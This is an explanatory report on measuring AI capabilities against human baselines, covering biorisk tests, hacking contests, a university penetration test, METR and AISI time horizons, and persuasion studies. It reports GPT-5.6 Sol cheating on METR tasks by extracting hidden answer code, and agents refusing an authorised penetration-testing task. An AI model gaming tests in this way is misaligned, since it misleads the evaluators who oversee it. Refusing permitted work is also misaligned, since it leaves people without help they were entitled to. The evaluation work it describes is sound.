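Some tests of hazardous knowledge already have expert baselines. In 2025 SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well someone can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that many questions include images, and that the questions were meant to be practically relevant and have answers nobody could find on the internet. The questions rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working in a laboratory.

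The experts in the baseline could use the internet, and each answered only questions in their own sub-areas of virology. The forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that even with these advantages they averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%.

The post also reports a comparison in which o3 answered the same subset of questions as each expert and outperformed 94% of the experts. Matching the questions avoids the main fault of the SuperGLUE baselines. The 94% figure also adds information to the two averages, because a model could beat the average expert by 20 points and still lose to a large minority of specialists.

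An expert average of 22% looks suspiciously low, and the scoring rule is probably part of the reason. In the current version of the VCT, each question has between four and ten statements, and a test-taker gets the mark only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. If someone judges each of six statements correctly with probability $q$, independently, they get the whole question right with probability $q^6$. An expert who is right about 77% of the statements therefore scores only 21%, while a model that is right about 90% of them scores 53%. The model's score is two and a half times the expert's, although it is only 13 percentage points more accurate on each statement. These figures are only illustrative, because real questions vary in length and the judgements aren't independent.

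Another possible explanation is that the answer key reflects the opinions of the few people who wrote it. If it mostly reflected their opinions, though, models that had never seen the key would be unlikely to match it exactly on half the questions. Random guessing would match it on about 6% of questions with four statements and 0.1% of those with ten. Some models may have seen questions during training, which could raise their scores whether or not the key is correct.

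Newer models have moved further ahead. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open model, Beam, with 12 other open models on four tests for which SecureBio has published expert results. For the VCT, it uses only the 107 of 279 questions in the July 2026 version that have no images.

| Test | Expert reference point | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
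| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 21.1% (experts' accuracy) | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% (above the median expert) | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% (above the median expert) | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% (above the average PhD-level biologist) | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

Beam's score on the VCT is based on 107 questions, so its standard error is nearly five points. Beam's 31-point lead over the experts is far too large to be luck in the choice of questions, but its 4.4-point deficit against GLM-5.2 could easily be due to chance.

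The expert figures are of different kinds. The 31% and 33% marks are scores that exceed the median expert, so they don't show how high the best experts scored. A model at 61% has passed the typical specialist, but it may have passed nearly all of them or only two thirds. On these two tests, the experts also answered questions chosen to fit their expertise while the models answered every question, so they did not take quite the same test. The selection probably favours the experts, who would presumably do worse outside their own fields.

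Models may also refuse to answer, which people in a paid study have little reason to do. SecureBio tested an unreleased model that set a new record on the VCT. But on the human-pathogen and molecular-biology tests, two older models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, did better on the questions they answered, though they refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Reflection AI counts a refusal on these tests as a wrong answer, so a model that refused half the questions and got 60% of the rest right would score 30%, just below the expert mark on the pathogen test. It would look no better than a typical specialist, although it knew far more. The score on answered questions can mislead too, because the refused questions may be harder or easier than the others. To find out what a model could do for someone who gets past its safeguards, an evaluator needs a version that does not refuse.

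WMDP, the public multiple-choice test whose biology part O'Brien and colleagues used, also has an expert baseline. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts experts at 60% and OpenAI's o1 at about 87%. That lead is slightly larger than o3's lead on the VCT, but it is weaker evidence of danger. Ho and Berg describe many WMDP questions as closer to a science quiz than to real work. They also have doubts about ProtocolQA, in which models look for errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. A real attacker could look up the correct procedure.

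### What developers should report about a baseline

Readers can judge a baseline only if they know how it was produced. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has three rules for developers that compare a model with people, each with a minimum requirement and a further one for full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | their number and qualifications, including an expert's field and education or experience | how the developer recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
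| The results | summary statistics, such as an average | the statistical uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any differences between the human test and the model's |
| The conditions | the time allowed, and resources such as internet access | how the developer motivated people, the time they spent on a typical question, and any problems |

All of this should appear in the developer's own report, even if someone else ran the baseline and described it elsewhere. Reflection AI's account of the VCT gives the experts' accuracy but not their number, time limit or pay, so a reader would have to look for these in other publications. Poor reporting was common earlier too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against *STREAM (ChemBio)*. All three included several of the recommended details,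 but inconsistently, and some details appeared in none of them.

If a developer tries many prompts on the model but gives people a short time limit and low pay, the human baseline will be too low, and the model will look more dangerous than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about this and gives an invented example of what a good baseline might look like. In the example, 15 experts with PhDs have eight hours each and earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus for scoring above 60%. Afterwards, 14 of the 15 rate their own effort as at least 8 out of 10.

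The invented experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, and their base pay alone comes to $24,000. Scores of 55% and 70% both fall inside that interval, so a careful and fairly expensive study can still fail to show which of two models with those scores has reached expert level. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many experts, or 60 people and $96,000 in base pay.

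### Experts or ordinary adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 paper from a Google DeepMind team (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a very different comparison group: a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The team would compare AI systems with these adults across ten broad mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and attention. People and systems would do the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.

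A system's result would be the share of the sample that it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues would expect a system above the median on all ten abilities to do well in many real situations. A system that outperformed 99% of people on every ability would match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but preferred the 99th percentile because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

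This design suits abilities that nearly all adults have to some degree. It would have helped SuperGLUE, whose online workers were neither typical adults nor experts in anything relevant. It fails for specialised skills, which the average adult doesn't have. If one adult in 10,000 can find a certain kind of software flaw, a random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 90% chance of containing nobody who can.

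*STREAM (ChemBio)* favours experts for chemical and biological tests. People often treat expert performance as the mark of high competence, and one of the main fears is that a model will let inexperienced people do what only trained specialists could do before. But "expert" covers a wide range. A professor of virology may never have worked with the virus in a question. In computer security, someone with 20 years' experience of company policy may have less relevant skill than a student who hunts for bugs every weekend. An evaluator can partly address this by matching questions to people's fields, as the VCT did, or by giving candidates a short practical test before admitting them.

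It would help in judging danger if novices also took the test, with ordinary internet access but no AI. Suppose experts score 60%, a model 55% and novices 50%. The model is close to expert level, but so are novices with a search engine, so the test probably doesn't capture what makes experts hard to replace. If the novices score 10%, the model can answer many questions that they can't. Measuring how much of that knowledge they could use would take a trial in which novices work with the model.

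The law restricts some human baselines and prohibits others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* provides sample text for a developer without a human baseline, using the example of a test of knowledge that falls under US export controls. The developer would have to ensure that every participant met the legal definition of a "US person", get approval for each technical area over six to twelve months, and pay for extra physical and digital security. If a task required making a banned substance, nobody could lawfully run the baseline. Showing dangerous questions to dozens of people also risks leaks, which could harm the public and compromise the test.

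### When every model beats the baseline

Ho and Berg found that AI systems scored below the expert baseline on most public biology tests in early 2023 and clearly above it by mid-2025. On the human-pathogen test, experts scored 31%, while all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows developers to leave out a human baseline when weaker models have already scored far above experts, because the comparison no longer helps to interpret a new result.

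Such a baseline can't separate one model from another. Beam came first on the human-pathogen test, but only eleventh of the 13 models on both of the tests in which models used software tools for a design task in biology. Those tests had only ten tasks each, so the ranking is rough. Still, Beam evidently wasn't one of the better models at longer practical work, even though it beat experts by 30 points on written questions.

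The old baseline still has some value because it shows when a developer can no longer cite the test as a reason for reassurance. Ho and Berg think a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little biological risk, while a good result is highly ambiguous. Once models score above experts, a developer therefore needs other grounds for reassurance.

The expert score also stays fixed while models improve. Reflection AI rates Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it makes no material difference compared with similar open models. Most of those models also score far above the experts. If developers compared each new model only with previous ones, every step could look small even as the whole field moved far past the experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of this problem, and an expert baseline from 2025 is one of the few fixed scores readers can use to detect it.

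Evaluators can also make the human baseline stronger. They could let specialists work in teams, give them a week instead of a few minutes for each question, or recruit the handful of people known to be the best in the field. This gets expensive quickly, but if a model still scores higher, "better than experts" is a considerably stronger claim than when the experts worked alone and in a hurry.

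## Security contests and tasks timed on people

Evaluators can compare a model with strong security specialists without recruiting them by entering it in a hacking contest. Thousands of people already enter these contests for prizes, practice or reputation, and the result is the model's rank among the entrants. Evaluators can also time people on a range of tasks and report how long a task must take people before the model usually fails. "It can do tasks that take a specialist an hour" is easier to picture than "it scored 90%", but the hour depends on which tasks the evaluators chose and which people they timed.

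### Capture-the-flag contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers put deliberate weaknesses in files and computer systems and hide a string of text, called a flag, behind each one. A team scores points by submitting the flag. A submitted flag is either right or wrong, so these contests avoid the disputed labels that make scores on datasets of vulnerable code hard to interpret.

In March 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, brought AI teams into two contests on the platform Hack The Box. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results. "AI vs. Humans" was a pilot with 20 challenges over 48 hours. Palisade had set the difficulty so that one of its older agents would solve about half of them. (An agent is a program in which a model uses tools and works through many steps by itself.) "Cyber Apocalypse" was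 a much larger annual event with more varied challenges. CAI, from the company Alias Robotics, was the best agent in both.

| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that registered | 403 | 8,129 |
| Teams that solved at least one challenge | 158 | 3,994 |
| Challenges CAI solved | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 |
| CAI's final rank | 20th | 859th |
| Position among registered teams | top 5% | top 11% |
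| Position among teams that solved something | top 13% | top 22% |

The last two rows describe the same performances. More than half of the registered teams in each contest solved nothing, and many may never have tried, so an agent could beat all of those teams by solving one challenge. One of Palisade's own agents solved five of the 62 challenges in Cyber Apocalypse and came 2,496th, ahead of 69% of registered teams. Its software wasn't designed to interact with outside machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required.

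The teams that solved at least one challenge ranged from casual players to professionals. If the organisers had admitted only the 1,000 best teams, CAI would have beaten 14% of them by solving the same 20 challenges. A percentile from an open contest therefore depends on who entered, and readers can't compare percentiles from two contests unless the entrants were similar.

The AI entrants were self-selected too. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI for offensive security, and none accepted, so there may have been stronger agents that nobody entered. The entrants also put in very different amounts of work. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on the software around their model, while Imperturbable's developer had spent 17. Both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges in AI vs. Humans, as did two others, including a lightly adapted version of Claude Code, a commercial programming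 assistant.

Four agents each finished one challenge short of a perfect score, so the pilot was too easy to separate them. Their ranks, between 20th and 33rd, reflected only speed. The AI teams were about as fast as the best human teams, though Petrov and Volkov had expected them to be faster. Some of the fast human players said they were experienced and already knew the standard techniques for such problems. This suggests that familiarity with those techniques helps a lot in these contests, and a model trained on thousands of published solutions also has that advantage.

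An agent's rank can also change during a contest. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Alias Robotics' own account of its results, reports that CAI was 22nd in Cyber Apocalypse after three hours and finished 859th. The paper seems to give three hours as CAI's total time in the contest, in which case the human teams had several more days to overtake it. The early rank mostly measures speed on the easier challenges.

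Alias Robotics also reports first places at several contests in 2025 and concludes that agents have turned this style of contest into "a solved game". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cyber Apocalypse, where CAI solved less than a third of the challenges. The company is more convincing when it asks what such contests measure if an agent can win one cheaply. It recommends attack-and-defence contests, in which each team protects its own systems while attacking the others.

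### Ten professionals and a university network

Players in capture-the-flag contests know that every challenge has a solution, whereas most of what an intruder looks at in a real network leads nowhere. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten professionals to look for vulnerabilities in a large university's live computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers gave the same task to six existing agents and to ARTEMIS, a new agent they had built. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises others, which can work on several parts of the network at once. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

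They scored each participant by adding up two numbers for every vulnerability $i$ that the participant found:

$$S = \sum_i (TC_i + W_i).$$

Here $W_i$ is the flaw's severity, from 1 point for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw, and $TC_i$ is the technical complexity of finding and exploiting the flaw. Participants lost some of the complexity points if they confirmed that a flaw existed without exploiting it. The table shows seven of the 15 results.

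| Rank | Participant | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
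| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals under a scoring rule that rewards sophistication. In ordinary penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission, to find the flaws), testers instead prioritize whatever an attacker could exploit most easily. The choice of rule affects some participants' ranks much more than ARTEMIS's. Professional 4 had 13 valid findings and the highest severity score but came fourth because those findings were technically simple. ARTEMIS would have come second on severity alone and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings.

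Ten people are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from the profession, beating nine of them would be consistent with beating anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100% of all such professionals. But they were volunteers who heard about the study through acquaintances and professional groups, and Professional 1 had studied the network from outside before the timed period began.

ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms. Two of its 11 reports were wrong (82% were valid), while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. But some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. The version that came second may have cost a different amount. The $18 figure also seems a little low, because a member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could shut them down.

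GPT-5's three results show how much a rank depends on elicitation. The model outperformed five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex, and none in CyAgent, so a test with CyAgent alone would have ranked it below all ten. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, although ARTEMIS ran the same underlying models without refusals.

A benchmark would not have predicted this. Lin and colleagues also ran ARTEMIS with GPT-5 on *Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 challenges from past capture-the-flag contests. It solved 48.6%, and CyAgent with GPT-5 solved 45.9%. These percentages match 18 and 17 challenges out of 37, so the two agents were nearly level on the puzzles, though they finished eight places apart on the real network. The difference is probably that searching 8,000 machines requires planning and record-keeping that a single puzzle doesn't.

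The study shows how ARTEMIS ranked among ten professionals who worked for about ten hours, but not how it would do against a university that was trying to keep it out. Every participant had a student-level account and legal permission, and a member of the IT staff watched the network for problems with the study. Ten hours was also a short time for such a large target. The professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities between them, but most were each spotted by only one or two people, so even the most productive professional found barely a quarter of the total.

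### The fastest team's time

*Cybench* rates each challenge's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team in the original contest took to solve it. Because the contest has already happened, readers can compare a model's score with human performance without recruiting participants. They can then say that the model solves challenges up to a certain first-solve time and fails on ones that took longer.

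However, the contest records are sometimes incomplete. For one challenge from a Hong Kong contest, the only evidence was an announcement 32 minutes after the start that ten teams had solved it, so *Cybench* uses 32 minutes. Another announcement, 4 hours and 52 minutes into the same contest, reported that four teams had solved a second challenge. The organisers had released a second wave of challenges after four hours. Because this challenge was labelled "easy", *Cybench* assumes it was in that wave and gives it 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the correct time could be nearly five hours.

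Even an accurately recorded first-solve time is hard to interpret, because it depends on how many teams entered. Suppose teams' times on a challenge have a median of two hours and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about a sixth of teams taking less than 44 minutes. The fastest of 100 teams would typically take about ten minutes, and the fastest of 1,000 about five. The same challenge would look half as long in the bigger contest, and both times are far shorter than the two hours a typical team would need.

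Human speed is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which tested several models on the 40 *Cybench* challenges, notes that the difficulty labels don't always reflect how well AI models do. For example, a step that requires a person to read thousands of lines of code may take a model a few seconds.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a more systematic version of this scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks that took them between one second and 16 hours. It then ran each model about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and fitted a curve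 relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

The curve is a logistic function. If $t$ is the length of a task in human time and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $k$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, makes a good example. Its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. Its 80% horizon, the length of task that it completes four times out of five, was only 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

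$$\left(\frac{289}{27}\right)^k = 4, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.585.$$

We can now work out the predicted success rate for tasks of any length. For a one-hour task it is

$$P(60) = \frac{1}{1 + (60/289)^{0.585}} \approx 71\%,$$

and for an eight-hour task it is about 43%. Each doubling in length lowers the odds of success by a third.

Opus 4.5 has a horizon of nearly five hours but would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, so the horizon doesn't mean the model can be trusted with every task a specialist does in an afternoon. The model could still be of some use beyond five hours, since the curve predicts about 22% success on tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, though this figure is an extrapolation because METR's longest tasks took people 16 hours. The curve predicts 99% success only on tasks of about seven seconds, which probably reflects the shape of a logistic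 function more than Opus 4.5's ability.

The curve is shallow partly because length is only one of the things that make a task difficult. A 50% success rate on five-hour tasks could mean that the model succeeds half the time on each task, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the rest. Someone deciding whether to give the model a particular job would want to know which is true, but they can't learn this from the horizon.

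A horizon also doesn't measure how long the model works. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network took 15.4 hours of machine time. That doesn't mean a specialist would have needed 15 hours, and a faster computer would shorten the run without making the model more capable.

### How much the human times matter

METR defines a task's length as the average time taken by the people who completed it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR's analysis treats this average as exactly known, although it may come from only a few attempts. The average also leaves out people who tried and failed. A task that half the people fail and the rest finish in two hours is harder than one that everyone finishes in two hours, but both are given the same length. Where nobody succeeded, METR used an estimate.

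Taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28–47%. People also differ a lot in speed. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical specialists by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.5, that would put the true horizon between about 2 and 11 hours.

The rate of improvement is much more secure. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor $c$, the horizons $h_1$ and $h_2$ of an older and a newer model are wrong by that factor too, and

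$$\frac{c\,h_2}{c\,h_1} = \frac{h_2}{h_1}.$$

The error cancels out of the growth rate. METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Another error would remain if METR gave its harder tasks to its best people. Those tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would really be growing faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this and has asked METR for the data.

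Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, is far more dismissive. He argues that the human times come from a tiny, biased sample of METR's peers, and that we learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. The first criticism is a good reason to distrust a statement such as "five hours", but it weakens the trend less, for the reason just given. His other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR itself had acknowledged. Every task is scored automatically, none involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. The lack of penalties matters greatly in security, because an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access for good and can't simply try again like a programmer whose code fails.

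### The Security Institute's horizons

METR's tasks came from software engineering and research, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. A time horizon for breaking into computers therefore has to be measured on security tasks. Petrov and Volkov calculated one from Cyber Apocalypse and found that AI agents had a 50% chance of solving challenges that took the median participant about an hour. Hack The Box timed participants from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag, so the hour may include meals, sleep and work on other challenges. When Petrov and Volkov used the times of stronger and weaker teams instead, the result stayed within the same order of magnitude.

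AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a larger effort, with tasks in areas such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and attacks on websites. AISI timed specialists on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate.

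In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024. The two organisations used different tasks and different testers, so the similar growth makes it less likely that either result is an accident of the tasks chosen.

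Then two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted. AISI couldn't determine by how much, because its longest task takes a specialist 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

A logistic curve can show where success falls off only if the model fails some tasks. If a model solves everything, a horizon of 100 hours fits the results as well as one of 1,000. Six tasks are also too few to establish reliability at that length. A model that could solve only 61% of all comparable tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all six in a random sample.

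The token limit makes models fail more often, which keeps the scale usable a little longer. Without it, AISI says, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for comparing models, because they all have the same budget, but the published horizons understate what an attacker with more money could get from the same model. AISI also has only a few human times for the six longest tasks, on which the newest models' results depend most.

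### One model with three horizons

METR ran out of long tasks at about the same time. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had moved to a revised set of tasks the month before, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even that set as nearly saturated.

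A different problem arose in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and got three very different horizons depending on how it scored those attempts.

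| Scoring of attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

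The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An employer who needs working software should count it as failure. Someone worried about intrusions has more reason to take it seriously, because extracting hidden files from a test environment is close to the skill that worries them. But cheating doesn't show that the model could have done the long programming task it was avoiding, so counting it as success on that task gives a score with no clear meaning.

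METR had to judge GPT-5.6 Sol in other ways, so it looked at benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend. It concluded that the model wasn't far beyond its best competitors. METR was therefore using the trend to help interpret a measurement that should have helped it interpret the trend.

METR published a new version of its scale in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. These lengths are estimates, because timing five specialists on a 200-hour task would take 1,000 hours of skilled work, and some of the five would probably give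 up.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve some caution. The models did poorly on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

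Results from everyday work are also more modest than a week-long horizon suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. We would expect a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's to complete about 75% of six-hour tasks. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI also estimated the human times and its staff may have used several models. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of programming, so a single time horizon could not describe what the agents can do.

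### Simulated networks and their defences

AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attack requires many steps in sequence. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. An early version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten. The later version was also the first model to complete a second range, which simulates an industrial control system. The improvement from three to six could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. However, the success on the second range makes a real improvement more likely.

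Human experts would need about 20 hours for the 32 steps, according to AISI figures in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This doesn't establish that Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 20 hours for real attacks. The 20 hours are an estimate, not a measurement of people doing the task, and a horizon can't be calculated from one task. If the real time were ten hours, the same six successes would be on a task half as long. AISI leaves its ranges out of its horizon calculations because it had only two.

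The ranges do show that a model can keep an attack going through dozens of dependent steps, which separate puzzles can't show. A model with a 98% chance of completing each of 32 steps, independently and with no retries, would finish the whole attack only 52% of the time. Completing a long attack consistently therefore requires either high reliability on each step or the ability to notice failures and recover from them.

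The network in The Last Ones was small and undefended, however, and AISI gave the models their initial access. The Zero Energy network, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, had much stronger protection and no planted route. AISI spent five months building it, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed much less of both.

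We could not have predicted from any of METR's three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol that it would fail Zero Energy every time, because the horizons measure general software work and nobody knows how long Zero Energy would take a specialist. The range clearly separates the newer models from the older one, but it doesn't show how any of them compares with humans.

AISI describes the results as a floor for what the models can do, and the disabled safeguards and modest costs support that reading. But the test conditions also made the attack easier, regardless of the model. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network had no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive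 Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre noted that the network may still be more secure than many companies' real networks.

The largest gap in these tests is the lack of an active defence. Zero Energy had automatic security software but nobody to respond to its alerts, so a model that makes 50 noisy attempts before one succeeds gets full marks, even though a competent security team might stop it at the third. The contests and time horizons don't measure this either, because their puzzles and programming tasks have no defenders. AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges. Results from those ranges would be the first in this family of tests to show how often a model gets caught.

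## Persuasion experiments with human persuaders as the comparison

An argument has no clear test of success, unlike an intrusion into a network. It may persuade one reader and irritate another, and no answer key can give the correct amount by which it should change people's minds. Researchers therefore measure persuasion by its effect on listeners, usually a change in their stated views or behavior. A shift of 12 points on a 100-point scale means little by itself, so the experiment also needs listeners who hear from a person or from nobody. This means persuasion studies usually include from the start the comparison that vulnerability datasets lack, although what a comparison with people shows depends largely on who the human persuaders are.

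### The design, step by step

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Each listener reads a statement, such as a policy proposal, and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns the listener to a model, a human persuader, a fixed text, or a control group that nobody tries to persuade.
3. The model or person argues for the statement, usually in a typed chat.
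4. The listener rates the statement again.
5. The researchers compare the groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference at the end should come from the persuasion. If $\bar{Y}_M$, $\bar{Y}_H$ and $\bar{Y}_0$ are the average final ratings with a model, a human persuader and no persuasion, the two effects are

$$E_M = \bar{Y}_M - \bar{Y}_0, \qquad E_H = \bar{Y}_H - \bar{Y}_0.$$

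In an invented example, every group starts at 40. The control group ends at 42, perhaps because some people thought more about the question, while the human persuaders' listeners end at 49 and the model's at 54. The human effect is then 7 points and the model's is 12. The model's 5-point lead doesn't depend on the control group, because $\bar{Y}_0$ cancels out in the subtraction. But the ratio would change if the control group had ended at 46, making the model look 2.7 times as persuasive as people instead of 1.7 times. A claim such as "five points more" is therefore more robust than "twice as persuasive".

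### From volunteers to paid persuaders

Anthropic published an early experiment of this kind, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in April 2024. It used 3,832 participants and 56 claims on subjects where few people have firm views, such as the ethics of space exploration. For each claim, three people each wrote a supporting argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author, and Anthropic's models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument. The human arguments shifted ratings most, but the difference from those by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, was not statistically significant.

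So the experiment didn't detect a difference between the two, but that doesn't show they were equal. The human writers weren't experts in persuasion. Anthropic also averaged each model's results over four prompts, although the prompt that allowed the model to invent facts worked best overall, so a user willing to lie could probably have done better than the average. As a control, Anthropic had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings barely moved, so careless clicking probably doesn't explain the changes on other topics. The control doesn't rule out that people raised their ratings on more debatable topics, such as space ethics, to please the researchers.

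*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single text with a debate of about ten minutes. Each of the 900 participants argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who did not have it. When GPT-4 did not have it, the odds were 21.9% higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher, so GPT-4 may have had no advantage.

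We can convert the first result into a chance of winning. An increase of 81.2% makes the odds 1.812 to 1, and

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} \approx 64.4\%.$$

GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of comparisons, leaving out ties. But its human opponents had no training and no reward for persuading anyone. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to become more convinced of the view they were defending, so the human opponents, on average, pushed people the wrong way.

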